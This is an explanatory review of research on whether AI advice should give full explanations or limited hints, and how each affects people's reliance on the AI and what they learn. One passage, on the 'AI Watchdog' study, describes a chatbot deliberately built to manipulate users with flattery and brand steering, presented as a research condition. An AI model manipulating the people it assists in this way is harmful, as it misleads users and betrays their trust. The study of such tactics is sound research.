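# Full explanations versus limited hints in AI advice: effects on reliance and learning

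## What informativeness means and how reliance and learning are measured

An AI system that can solve a problem may give the answer, explain it, or offer only a hint. Some researchers think fuller guidance improves people's decisions and understanding, while others think limited help makes people think and stops them from relying on the AI. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe both positions in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development* and note that few studies have isolated the effect of the amount of information.

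"More help" can mean more of the answer or more of the reasoning behind it. Saying that help "works" can mean that people score higher while they have it or that they can do more once it is gone.

### Five ways to help with a fraction

Take the problem 5/6 − 1/3, which Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, give as an example of the easy fractions in their experiments. It takes three steps: find a common denominator (6), rewrite 1/3 as 2/6, and subtract to get 3/6, which is 1/2. An AI could help in any of these ways:

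| Kind of advice | What the person reads | How much of the answer | How much of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pointer | "Check your denominators." | None | Almost none |
| The first step | "Use 6 as the common denominator." | None | One step, without its reason |
| The answer alone | "1/2." | All | None |
| The answer with full working | "Thirds and sixths are pieces of different sizes, so put both in sixths. 1/3 is 2/6. Then 5/6 − 2/6 = 3/6, which is 1/2." | All | All |
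| The working with the last step missing | "Thirds and sixths are pieces of different sizes, so put both in sixths. 1/3 is 2/6. Now subtract." | None | All but the last step |

A *recommendation* names the answer or the action to take. A *hint* narrows or directs the search but leaves the person to reach the answer. The last row of the table is therefore still a hint, though it reveals far more than "check your denominators". A *full explanation* gives all the reasoning, usually with the answer. A *partial explanation* is a recommendation with only some of its reasoning, such as "1/2, because 1/3 is 2/6".

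*Informativeness* is how much of the solution, or of the reasoning behind it, a piece of advice reveals. These are two separate scales. The bare answer "1/2" to a fractions problem reveals the whole solution but none of the reasoning, while the working without its last step reveals almost all of the reasoning but not the answer. Which is more informative depends on what the information is for. Someone who has to hand in a number wants the 1/2, but someone who has to solve ten more fractions problems tomorrow without help would presumably do better with the working.

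Designers of tutoring software tend to combine the two scales into one. Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, describes a tutor for university programming courses with eight levels of help: encouragement, a restatement of the problem, a pointer to the relevant concept, a leading question about the next step, a description of the approach in words, a worked example on a different problem, an outline of the program with its key lines blank, and the full program. Most of these levels differ only in how much reasoning they provide. A student at the sixth level has seen a complete piece of reasoning but none of the program the exercise asks for. No level gives a bare answer, presumably because in programming the answer and the working are more or less the same text. *AdaTutor* (2026) likewise sorts tutoring strategies by how much of the reasoning the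 tutor provides, and a tutor can use most of them without giving the answer.

The missing piece can also come before the end. In *Exploring the Design and Impact of Interactive Worked Examples* (2026), a logic tutor supplies every statement in a proof but leaves out some of the justifications that connect them. The student sees all the steps and has to work out why the unexplained ones are valid. The fraction version would be "5/6 − 1/3 = 5/6 − 2/6 = 1/2; why can you write 2/6 for 1/3?"

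A system that only gives hints can reveal as much over a few requests as one that gives the full solution. *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2026) defines a next-step hint as one that suggests the exact next action. Three such hints in a row finish the fraction problem, and students who take one after another may learn what to do next without learning why. A fair comparison therefore has to count all the help a person received.

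### Accuracy is a separate property

*Accuracy* is how often advice is correct, regardless of how much it reveals. All the advice in the table above is correct. Suppose the AI had instead written, "Subtract the tops, 5 − 1 = 4. Subtract the bottoms, 6 − 3 = 3. The answer is 4/3." This is as informative as the full working because it gives an answer and every step towards it, but it is wrong (4/3 is larger than the 5/6 it started from). The hint "Check your denominators" reveals very little but is sound advice.

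Experimenters can set how much information advice contains and how often it is wrong independently. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) fixed their AI's advice to be right on four of every six logic questions. They showed some participants the advice alone and others the advice with key phrases highlighted as an explanation, which changed the information on the screen but not the error rate. If an experiment changes both at once, researchers can't tell which one affected the participants.

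*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, discusses cases in which the AI's prediction is right but its explanation is wrong, or the other way round. Correctness is also a loose standard for hints. "Check your denominators" is hardly ever false, but it is useless on a problem whose denominators already match.

### Reliance

*Reliance* is how often, how early and to what extent a person uses the advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is a state of mind. A person may distrust a system and still have to use it, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for observing what people do.

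When the advice is a recommendation, there are four possibilities:

| | The person accepts it | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| **The advice is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

Most experimenters collect the data for such a table in two stages. The participant answers alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer; 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed worked this way. He et al. give formulas for two common counts. The *agreement fraction* is the share of all final answers that match the AI's. The *switch fraction* is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer. If someone answers ten questions, initially agrees with the AI on six, and switches to its answer on three of the other four, the agreement fraction is 9/10 and the switch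 fraction is 3/4. The agreement fraction overstates the AI's influence here, because six of the nine agreements would have happened without the AI.

Neither count shows whether switching was wise, so He and colleagues use two other measures. The first is how often people switched when they began wrong and the AI was right. The second is how often people kept their answer when they began right and the AI was wrong. Someone who always defers to the AI scores perfectly on the first and zero on the second.

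Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, think the four-way table too crude even so. It ignores the odds the person faced. Following an AI that was about as likely as oneself to be right is a small mistake if the AI turns out wrong; following one that was much less likely to be right is a large mistake, and the table counts them alike. They define the level of reliance as a conditional probability,

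γ = Pr(final choice = AI's advice | AI's advice ≠ person's own answer),

and speak of overreliance only when γ is higher than it would be for an ideally rational person with the same information. Their framework also separates following the AI too often from following it on the wrong occasions: two people can accept the same share of its advice and do very differently. The objection seems right. Still, the simpler usage is common in experiments (13 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review report overreliance as agreement with wrong advice), and it is the one that the word carries from here on.

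When an experiment uses an AI that is always correct, the bottom row of the table is empty and overreliance cannot occur, however much people use the AI. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of the participants with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers directly. The assistant had the correct solutions in its instructions, so this was *heavy use* rather than overreliance. Wu and colleagues, whose simulated AI never erred, measured heavy use by the share of problems on which a person asked for help, how long the person waited before asking, and the share of solving time the person spent working alone.

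Hints need measures of this sort anyway, because students can't accept or reject "check your denominators" the way they can accept or reject "1/2". Ibrahim and colleagues make a similar complaint about chatbots in general, saying that people take one piece of a reply, drop the rest and ask again, so there is no single moment of acceptance to record. Tutoring researchers, who have studied how students use hints for decades, look at patterns of asking. *Hint abuse* is requesting hints in quick succession without engaging with the material, and *help avoidance* is not asking for help when one needs it.

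### Why learning needs a test without the AI

*Assisted performance* is how well people do while the AI is available. It matters in its own right, and may be all that matters for someone who will always have the AI. But it cannot measure learning, because the score reflects the combined work of the person and the AI. A participant in Liu and colleagues' experiments could type "answer?", copy the reply and get a fraction problem right without thinking about fractions.

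Psychologists distinguished learning from performance long before chatbots existed. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define learning as relatively permanent change that supports later retention and transfer to new situations, and performance as the temporary fluctuation observable during practice. They trace the distinction back to experiments on rats. In a classic 1930 study, rats that found no food in a maze wandered about and seemed to learn nothing for ten days. When food appeared on day 11, their errors dropped almost at once to the level of rats that had been getting food all along, which showed that they had already been learning the maze. Performance can also improve without a matching gain in learning. Practising one thing repeatedly usually raises scores during practice, but spreading the practice out usually improves retention more.

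Research on AI in education has often confused task performance with learning. In *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025) single out a meta-analysis of 69 studies that set out to examine "student learning" and reported a large benefit for academic performance. They suspect much of that benefit was immediate success on the task. Performance and learning can even move in opposite directions. In a school mathematics trial summarised in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), AI access raised practice performance by 48% but lowered unassisted exam performance by 17%.

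Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, show how to separate what students learned from what the AI wrote. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, some with AI and some without. Graders preferred the essays of the students with AI, but a detector flagged more of that text as machine-written, so the higher grades could reflect learning, the AI's prose or both. A week later, all the students wrote another essay on the same topic without AI. Those who had used AI the first time still wrote somewhat better essays, which is evidence that they had learned more.

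The standard design has three phases: a test without AI, a period of practice with or without it, and a final *unassisted test*. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people solved three easy fraction problems alone, practised on eleven more with or without an AI assistant, and then did a final three without help. Their first experiment had no opening test, so they had to screen out people with weak arithmetic by their scores during practice. Weak participants in the AI group passed this screen because the AI supplied answers. The researchers dropped 43 of 163 people from the group without AI but only 6 of 191 from the group with it, which may have left the AI group weaker to begin with. The AI group went on to solve 17 percentage points fewer of the final problems. In the second experiment, which included the opening test, the deficit was 6 points.

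The people who practise without AI are the *control group*. They are needed because people get better at fractions by practising, so a rise in scores from the first test to the last is weak evidence that the AI helped. The What Works Clearinghouse (WWC), which reviews education research for the US Department of Education, does not consider studies that only compare a single group before and after. *Random assignment* means placing people in groups by chance. With enough people, the groups should start out alike in ability, motivation and everything else, including what nobody measured.

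In Liu and colleagues' study, participants with AI chose how to use it. Those who said they had used it for hints or clarification solved 76% of the final problems, compared with 65% for those who said they had used it for direct answers. The hints may not explain this difference, because people who ask for a hint when they could easily get the answer may also try harder on a test. The researchers caution that the comparison need not be causal.

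Experimenters usually report the difference between two groups as an *effect size*, which is the gap between their average scores divided by the *standard deviation*, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. This lets readers compare results across tests. In Contractor and Reyes's study, students with AI access scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group on the multiple-choice test straight after studying, an effect of 0.28 standard deviations. A week later the gap was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations. The gap in points nearly halved, but the effect size fell by only a quarter because scores on the later test were less spread out. As a rough guide, WWC's *Glossary of Terms* (2024) classifies an effect of 0.25 or more as substantively important.

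Contractor and Reyes found that AI access raised unassisted scores, while Liu and colleagues found that it lowered them, so the same design can produce either result. Because both experiments compared AI with no AI, neither can show whether a hint would have served people better than an answer. To test this, experimenters have to randomly assign people to different amounts of advice and include a group without AI to show whether any of those amounts is better than practising alone. Wu and colleagues did this with logic puzzles.

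## The case for fuller guidance

Educational psychologists who favor fuller guidance argue that beginners learn more when someone shows them the whole solution. Some researchers who study AI advice favor it because they think people who can see the reasons for a recommendation are better able to catch its mistakes.

### Working memory and worked examples

The learning argument for fuller guidance is much older than AI assistants. Kirschner, Sweller and Clark (2006), in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work*, start from the limits of working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. New information fades from it within about 30 seconds unless the person rehearses it. It holds about seven new items, or perhaps only four, and they conjecture that the number falls to two or three when a person must also work on them. These limits don't apply to familiar material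 because people can recall it from long-term memory. Chess experts who glance at a position from a real game can rebuild it far better than novices can, but they lose this advantage when the pieces are placed at random, because their skill comes from a large store of positions they already know.

On this view, the purpose of teaching is to change long-term memory, and searching for a solution is a poor way to do it. Suppose a beginner faces 5/6 − 1/3 with only the hint "check your denominators". They have to keep in mind both fractions, the goal, what they have tried and what went wrong, which leaves little capacity for noticing why sixths work. They may eventually reach 1/2 but be no faster on the next problem. Kirschner and colleagues say that people can search for long periods with very little change in long-term memory.

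Kirschner and colleagues are arguing against constructivists, who hold that learners build their own understanding and should therefore receive a goal and only some of the information. Kirschner and colleagues accept that learners do this but deny that it is a reason to withhold anything. They argue that a student given a full explanation still has to make sense of it, and will end up with a more accurate picture with less effort. In a later article, which Research School Network's *Fully Guided Instruction* quotes, they claim that partial guidance is less effective than full guidance "for everyone but experts", who already know enough to guide themselves.

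Their main evidence is the *worked-example effect*. A worked example is a problem with its solution written out step by step. *Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000) reproduces one about drawing two balls from a box of three red and two white. The chance of a red first is 3/5, the chance of a white second is then 2/4, and the chance of both is 3/5 × 2/4 = 3/10. In Sweller and Cooper's algebra experiments (1985), students got through worked examples much faster than other students could solve the same sort of problem. Afterwards, they solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. The benefit did not extend to problems with a different structure, so the students seem to have learned how to solve particular types of problem rather than algebra in general.

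A geometry experiment by Tarmizi and Sweller (1988), which Atkinson and colleagues describe in detail, is a better test of the theory because the worked examples failed. One group of students practised on six pairs of problems about circles, while another had similar pairs with a full solution to the first problem in each. Both groups had the same amount of time and then took a three-problem test. The worked examples gave no advantage on any measure, and the students who had solved everything themselves finished the test problems faster. Tarmizi and Sweller had expected difficulty because the solutions were separate from the diagrams. Students had to keep matching lines of text to parts of the figure, which used up the working memory that the examples were supposed to free. In two further experiments they wrote the explanations into the diagrams, and the students with worked examples then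 learned more than those who solved the problems. Ward and Sweller later found similar results with high school physics homework.

Fuller guidance stopped helping when it was laborious to read, as expected if it helps by saving mental effort. A chatbot that prints five paragraphs under a diagram is giving guidance closer to the kind that didn't help.

The students without worked examples in these experiments had no help at all, so the results show that a full solution can beat unaided practice, but not that it beats a good hint. Research on feedback comes closer to testing this, because it compares types of computer feedback given after a student answers a question. *Knowledge of results* is whether the answer was right, *knowledge of the correct response* is the right answer, and *elaborated feedback* adds something more, usually an explanation.

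Mertens, Finn and Lindner (2022), in *Effects of computer-based feedback on lower- and higher-order learning outcomes*, combined 163 effect sizes from 77 experiments in a network meta-analysis, which can rank treatments that few experiments compare directly by using their results against a third treatment. Elaborated feedback was the most likely to be the best, both for remembering material and for applying it to new problems. An earlier meta-analysis of 40 studies, *Effects of feedback in a computer-based learning environment on students' learning outcomes*, found average effects of 0.49 standard deviations for elaborated feedback, 0.32 for giving the correct answer and 0.05 for saying only whether an answer was right or wrong. Individual effects ranged from −0.78 to 2.29, so an average is a poor guide to what any one piece of feedback will do. Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The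 Power of Feedback Revisited*, covered 435 studies of feedback of all kinds and also found that its effect depended heavily on how much information it carried.

"Elaborated" is a loose category, though, and it can include hints. *The Impact of Computer-Based Feedback Strategies on Students' Learning* separates hints from explanations, using 117 effect sizes from 46 studies. Explanations had a statistically significant benefit, while hints had one only when students had to keep answering until they were right. Among students with little prior knowledge, explanations were the only kind of feedback with a significant benefit. This supports Kirschner and colleagues, but it does not show that explanations beat hints, since an effect can miss significance simply because few studies measured it.

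*Elaborated feedback and learning* randomly assigned 107 undergraduates to receive either concise solution steps or only the key formula. Students who received the steps did better on new problems if they had to write their own answers during practice. The steps also reduced mental load that contributes nothing to learning, as the theory predicts.

Extra information does not always help people learn. In the two experiments reported in *The Effects of Different Feedback Types on Learning With Mobile Quiz Apps*, people who got additional facts about the right answer learned no more than people who got only the answer. This seems compatible with the theory, because the apps taught factual knowledge, which involves little reasoning to explain, and additional facts about an answer don't explain why it is right.

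### Making advice cheap to check

The reliance argument concerns people who have to decide whether to accept a recommendation. By the early 2020s, several experiments had cast doubt on it by finding that adding explanations left overreliance unchanged or made it worse. One interpretation was that people are mentally lazy and take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed instead that people weigh the effort each option takes against its benefits, perhaps without being aware of it. They can accept the advice, which takes no effort but is sometimes wrong, or engage with the task by solving it themselves or checking the AI's work. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking take much less effort than solving.

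A simplified calculation shows how an explanation can make checking an AI's answer worthwhile. Suppose that a right answer is worth *b*, that the AI is right 80% of the time, and that checking takes effort worth *c* and catches every mistake. Someone who accepts every answer gets 0.8*b* on average. Someone who checks gets *b* − *c*, ignoring the work of finding the right answer after catching a mistake. Checking is therefore worthwhile when *c* is less than 0.2*b*. If the AI gives a bare answer, the only way to check may be to solve the whole problem, so *c* is large for hard problems. An explanation can reduce *c*, while higher stakes raise the threshold by increasing *b*.

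Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with advice from a simulated AI. The researchers set the AI to be right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only the recommended exit. Others also saw the path to it highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

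In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted path did not detectably change overreliance in small mazes (10 squares by 10) or medium ones (25 by 25). In the largest mazes (50 by 50) it reduced overreliance, and an unplanned analysis found that it also raised accuracy. This roughly matches the model's prediction, because small mazes are so easy to solve that people don't need help checking them, although the researchers had expected an effect in the medium mazes too.

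They then showed a new group the path in words ("left, left, up, right, down"), which reveals exactly as much as the highlighting but takes far more effort to follow. Overreliance was higher than with highlighting and no different from when people were given only the exit. The extra information alone therefore did not reduce overreliance for this group. Geometry students had the same trouble with solutions that they had to match to a diagram.

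In a third, exploratory experiment, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and overreliance fell to 0%. Only 15 people saw this version. It is also hard to see how a real system could offer this cue, since an AI able to detect where its path broke the rules could have chosen a different one.

In a fourth experiment, 114 people each did some large mazes for a bonus of 1 cent and others for 50 cents. By the calculation above, perfect checking is worth a fifth of a cent on the 1-cent mazes and 10 cents on the 50-cent mazes. Overreliance was lower when the bonus was higher, and lower with highlighting than without it.

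The last experiment measured how much pay people would give up for an explanation. Participants chose between doing a maze with only the recommended exit for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation as well for 50. If they chose the explanation, its reward dropped to 25 for the next choice; if not, it rose to 75. This continued for five rounds, and the final reward was used to calculate how much pay each person would give up. People gave up about 17 credits more in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for highlighting than for written directions.

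These experiments make a good case that overreliance changes with effort and reward. But mazes suit the argument unusually well, because following a path is much easier than finding one and a wrong path is easy to spot. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that they used perfect explanations and that many real ones show only roughly what influenced an AI's answer, which may not help people tell whether the answer is true.

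### Professionals with heatmaps

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested ordinary AI explanations on people doing their own jobs. In one experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects. In the other, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw the AI's score, from 0 to 100, for each picture, and a randomly chosen half also saw a heatmap colouring the areas the AI flagged as suspicious. Both groups saw the same scores, so the accuracy of the advice cannot explain any difference between them. This report counts the heatmap as a partial explanation because it shows where the AI found something but not what is wrong with it.

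| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of two success rates, one for faulty items and one for sound ones, so nobody can score well by calling everything sound. The heatmaps raised balanced accuracy in both experiments without slowing anyone down. Both professions did worse without heatmaps, and slightly better with them, than the AI would have done alone (95.6% on the circuit boards and 82.2% on the X-rays).

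The last row of the table shows that factory workers with heatmaps caught more of the AI's mistakes, but radiologists with heatmaps caught fewer. The radiologists still improved because they accepted more of the AI's correct advice, mainly when it said that a lung was clear. Radiologists with and without heatmaps found the same share of lesions, 90.4%. For radiologists, the heatmaps therefore reduced underreliance and may have increased overreliance. Both figures for wrong advice are uncertain, because the AI's published success rates imply only five errors among the 200 circuit boards and five among the 50 X-rays.

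*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) may look like evidence against fuller guidance. Participants guessed from census details whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then chose between their own guess and an AI's. The paper's two experiments differ greatly in strength. In the first, with 72 people, some saw the AI's *confidence score*, meaning how often it was right about similar cases. They switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while people without the score switched about equally often at all confidence levels. The score therefore helped people tell good advice from doubtful advice, but it did not make their final answers more accurate, probably because the cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for them, so their own guesses were no better than the doubtful advice they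 rejected.

The second experiment tested explanations, in the form of bars showing how much age, occupation and other factors had pushed the AI towards its answer. Zhang and colleagues found that the explanations had no effect on when people switched or on how accurate they were. But only nine people saw the explanations, and the researchers compared them with two groups of nine from the first experiment. A sample that small could easily miss a useful effect, so the paper is much better evidence about confidence scores than about explanations. Even if explanations really had no effect here, that would not contradict Vasconcelos and colleagues, because a bar showing that occupation counted heavily gives a person no way to find out what somebody earned in 1994.

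More recent evidence is mixed at best. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation. Their accuracy was 49.8% after the answer and 48.8% after the explanation, although their confidence rose during the experiment. They had read that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done far better by copying its answers. Participants always saw the explanation after deciding what to do with the advice, so it might have had more effect if it had appeared with the answer.

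### Whether anyone learned anything

The factory workers, the radiologists and the maze solvers all finished with a questionnaire rather than an unassisted test, so their better decisions are not evidence of learning. A worker who has looked at heatmaps for a month may have learned where circuit boards tend to fail, or may have stopped looking anywhere the heatmap doesn't colour. Supporters of fuller guidance can cite these results if they care only about decisions made with the AI at hand. To argue that explanations also teach, they have to rely on the classroom research, which mostly concerns lessons and quizzes that somebody had prepared and checked.

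In *Towards Effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schemmer, Bartos and colleagues (2023) asked 100 people to tell apart four kinds of black bird. Participants classified eight pictures alone, then sixteen with an AI's advice, then another eight alone. Half of them saw only the AI's answer. The other half also saw pictures of the species the AI had named and of the most similar birds from another species. The AI was wrong on half the pictures in both groups. People who saw the examples classified an average of 0.63 more pictures correctly in the second unassisted test than in the first, while people who saw only the answers classified 0.19 fewer, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). The examples had no significant direct effect on reliance. But people who learned more were better at keeping a right answer when the AI gave them a wrong one, which suggests that explanations might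 reduce overreliance by teaching people the task.

The result is fragile. Schemmer and colleagues excluded a few participants with extreme scores, including one in the group with examples who got five fewer pictures right on the second test than on the first. With that person included, the group's gain falls to about 0.5 and the difference between the groups is no longer significant at the 5% level. The examples also had correct labels even when the AI's answer was wrong, while the other group never found out whether any answer was right and so had almost nothing to learn from. The people with examples may have benefited more from seeing extra, correctly labelled birds than from an account of the AI's reasoning. They also took longer, about 12½ minutes on average against 9. Nobody received a hint such as "look at the beak", which might have made people study the birds just as closely.

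## The case for limited help

Supporters of limited help think people learn more, and catch more of an AI's mistakes, when they have to do some of the thinking themselves. The claim about learning comes from research on memory, and the claim about mistakes from research on the shortcuts people take when making decisions.

### Producing an answer and reading one

People tend to remember what they have produced better than what they have read, which psychologists call the *generation effect*. In the experiments that gave the effect its name, Slamecka and Graf (1978) had people read some word pairs in full, such as "rapid – fast". For other pairs, they saw only "rapid – f" and had to supply the second word. This was easy, but people later remembered the words they had supplied better than those they had read. The letter "f" is a hint in the sense used here, and the complete pair gives the answer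 away.

The benefit of mental effort can take days to appear. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had 120 students read short passages of prose. The students then either read a passage again or wrote down as much of it as they could remember, without any feedback. These are the shares of the passage they recalled on a final test:

| Time until the final test | After reading it again | After recalling it from memory |
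|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
| 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| 1 week | 42% | 56% |

An experimenter who stopped after five minutes would have concluded that rereading was better.

The usual explanation is that recalling something makes it easier to recall again, and that difficult recall helps more than easy recall, provided it succeeds. Robert Bjork, whose review with Soderstrom separates learning from performance, calls such conditions *desirable difficulties*. They slow people down or cause more errors during practice but improve what people can do later. Spreading practice out over time is another example. On this view, an AI that supplies the common denominator for 5/6 − 1/3 removes the recall that would have helped the student remember how to find one.

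The search must succeed, and that depends heavily on what the learner already knows. Roediger and Karpicke's students had already read the passage, so they had something to recall, but someone who has never added or subtracted fractions can't recall the method. Bjork himself says that a difficulty is undesirable when learners lack the knowledge to overcome it. His view is fairly close to that of Kirschner and colleagues, whose argument for full guidance concerns beginners. They disagree mainly about how soon a learner knows enough to benefit from struggling.

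Research on physical skills suggests that giving help too often can also impede learning. In one experiment, Winstein and Schmidt (1990) had people practice a lever movement. They told one group how accurate they had been after every attempt, and the other after only about half of their attempts, less and less often as practice went on. Both groups did about equally well during practice, but the group with less feedback did better the next day, when neither group got any. One explanation is that people who get constant feedback rely on it to correct their movements and don't learn to notice their own errors. An AI that comments on every line of a student's work might also keep the student from learning to notice errors, even if each comment is only a hint.

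Liu and colleagues found that people solved fewer fraction problems alone after practising with an AI, which fits this theory. But we can't infer from that experiment, or from Slamecka and Graf's word lists, how much of a solution an AI should reveal to someone who is stuck.

### An explanation as a sign of competence

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) base their argument about reliance on *dual-process theory*, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. People use fast thinking for most decisions because it takes less effort and usually works. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people therefore rarely study each recommendation and its explanation, and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is and accept or reject its advice by habit.

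If so, a detailed explanation can backfire. Suppose an AI gives sensible reasons for its first eight recommendations and bad ones for the ninth. Someone who has stopped reading the reasons will accept the ninth as well, even though the bad reasons are on the screen. They may even accept it more readily than a bare answer, because an AI that gives reasons seems competent. Kim, Vaughan and Liao (2025) cite earlier research suggesting that the mere presence of an explanation can increase trust and reliance, whether or not they are warranted.

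Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments count against the strongest version of this view, since people did use explanations that made mistakes easy to see. But many explanations take work to check, and a person who accepts advice by habit won't start checking. To get people to start, Buçinca and colleagues borrowed the idea of *cognitive forcing* from medicine, where a doctor may have to complete a checklist, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or explicitly rule out an alternative.

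### Making people think first

In their experiment, participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate with one that had little carbohydrate but a similar flavour. They chose both ingredients from lists of about ten. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had failed to recognise that ingredient in the photograph and suggested replacing the one with the next most carbohydrate.

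Some participants worked without the AI. Others had a *simple explanation*: they immediately saw the ingredients the AI had recognised and its four best substitutions, with the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour for each. One version of this also displayed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The remaining participants used one of three cognitive forcing designs:

- *On demand*: the advice and explanation appeared only if the person clicked a button.
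- *Update*: the person made a decision alone, then saw the advice and explanation and could change it.
- *Wait*: the person saw a message that the AI was processing the image for 30 seconds before the advice and explanation appeared.

The analysis covered 199 people. Each person used two randomly chosen designs and answered 12 scored questions with each. The AI was wrong on three questions in each set of 12. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the forcing designs and reported their results together. The table shows the results for choosing which ingredient to remove.

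| | No AI | Simple explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%. It also more than tripled the share of right choices on questions the AI got wrong, though people without any AI still did much better on those questions. The results were weaker for the full task, which also required choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, people with cognitive forcing got 9% of these decisions right, compared with 3% for people with simple explanations. Overreliance fell from 30% to 26%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

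Cognitive forcing did not make people more accurate overall. They did much better when the AI was wrong, so they must have done worse when it was right. By a rough calculation from the averages in the table, they chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time in those cases, against 72% for people with simple explanations. The designs therefore seem to have made people somewhat more sceptical of good advice too.

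The experiment is often cited for finding that people liked the most effective designs least. The evidence for this is mostly a correlation: people who trusted a system less, and were less keen to use it often, did better when the AI was wrong. They rated the system after using it, so noticing the AI's mistakes may have lowered their trust. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.72 with cognitive forcing and 3.91 with simple explanations, and average willingness to use the system often was 3.62 and 3.78. Neither gap was statistically significant, although people found the forcing designs more complex. Still, the finding is plausible. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which students preferred passive teaching and thought they learned more from it, but learned more from teaching that demanded more effort.

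People in the forcing designs who saw the advice got the same recommendation and explanation as everyone else with an AI, apart from the confidence message. The differences were when the advice arrived and what they had to do first. The experiment is therefore good evidence for making people think before they read advice, but not for giving them less advice.

### Later tests of cognitive forcing

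Newer experiments have had less success. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics, such as flattery and steering them towards a brand. People with no protection followed 71.7% of its manipulative recommendations. Warnings during the conversation reduced this to 53.7%. But when people also had to write a reply to each warning, which was meant to make them reflect, there was no detectable benefit over having no protection.

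One possible reason is that composing a reply took attention away from the chatbot's message, though the researchers did not measure attention. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit. It also tested resistance to manipulation, which may differ from noticing an honest mistake. *AI Watchdog* cites another 2026 experiment, on mental health emergencies, in which cognitive forcing did not counteract biased AI advice.

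What people have to think about also seems to matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people judged whether an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks contained errors. People who used a design called Assumptions were the most accurate. Those who used one called WhatIf were the least accurate, even compared with people who had no cognitive forcing, though only some of the differences between designs were statistically significant.

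### Leaving out part of the explanation

De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested partial explanations, a form of cognitive forcing that does reveal less. In one experiment, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a graph (a set of points joined by lines). In the other, 210 people corrected text. Both experiments compared giving no explanation, a partial explanation and a full explanation alongside the AI's suggestions.

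A partial explanation is supposed to make people complete the reasoning themselves. An AI that recommends a path might, for example, add up the distances for the first half and leave the person to add up the rest. A person who does this checks the recommendation and may find that it is wrong.

But people can choose not to do the reasoning that limited help leaves to them. De Jong (2026) reports in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* that participants in the 2025 study engaged with the cognitive forcing when they felt able to reason for themselves, and otherwise relied on the AI's suggestion. This is a problem for supporters of limited help, because people who find a task too hard to do alone are often the ones who most need to check the AI's answer.

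Vasconcelos and colleagues' account of effort and benefit would predict that leaving out part of an explanation, which makes checking harder, helps only if completing the explanation engages people more than the extra work puts them off. *AI Watchdog* cites earlier research as showing that partial explanations reduce overreliance less than full ones. If that holds generally, a partial explanation is a compromise between a full explanation and none, and the reliance argument does not favour withholding reasons that people could use to catch a mistake.

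### The cost of rejecting good advice

A person can avoid overreliance completely by ignoring the AI, so a design that reduces overreliance is useful only if it does not make people reject too much good advice. How much is too much depends on how often the AI is right.

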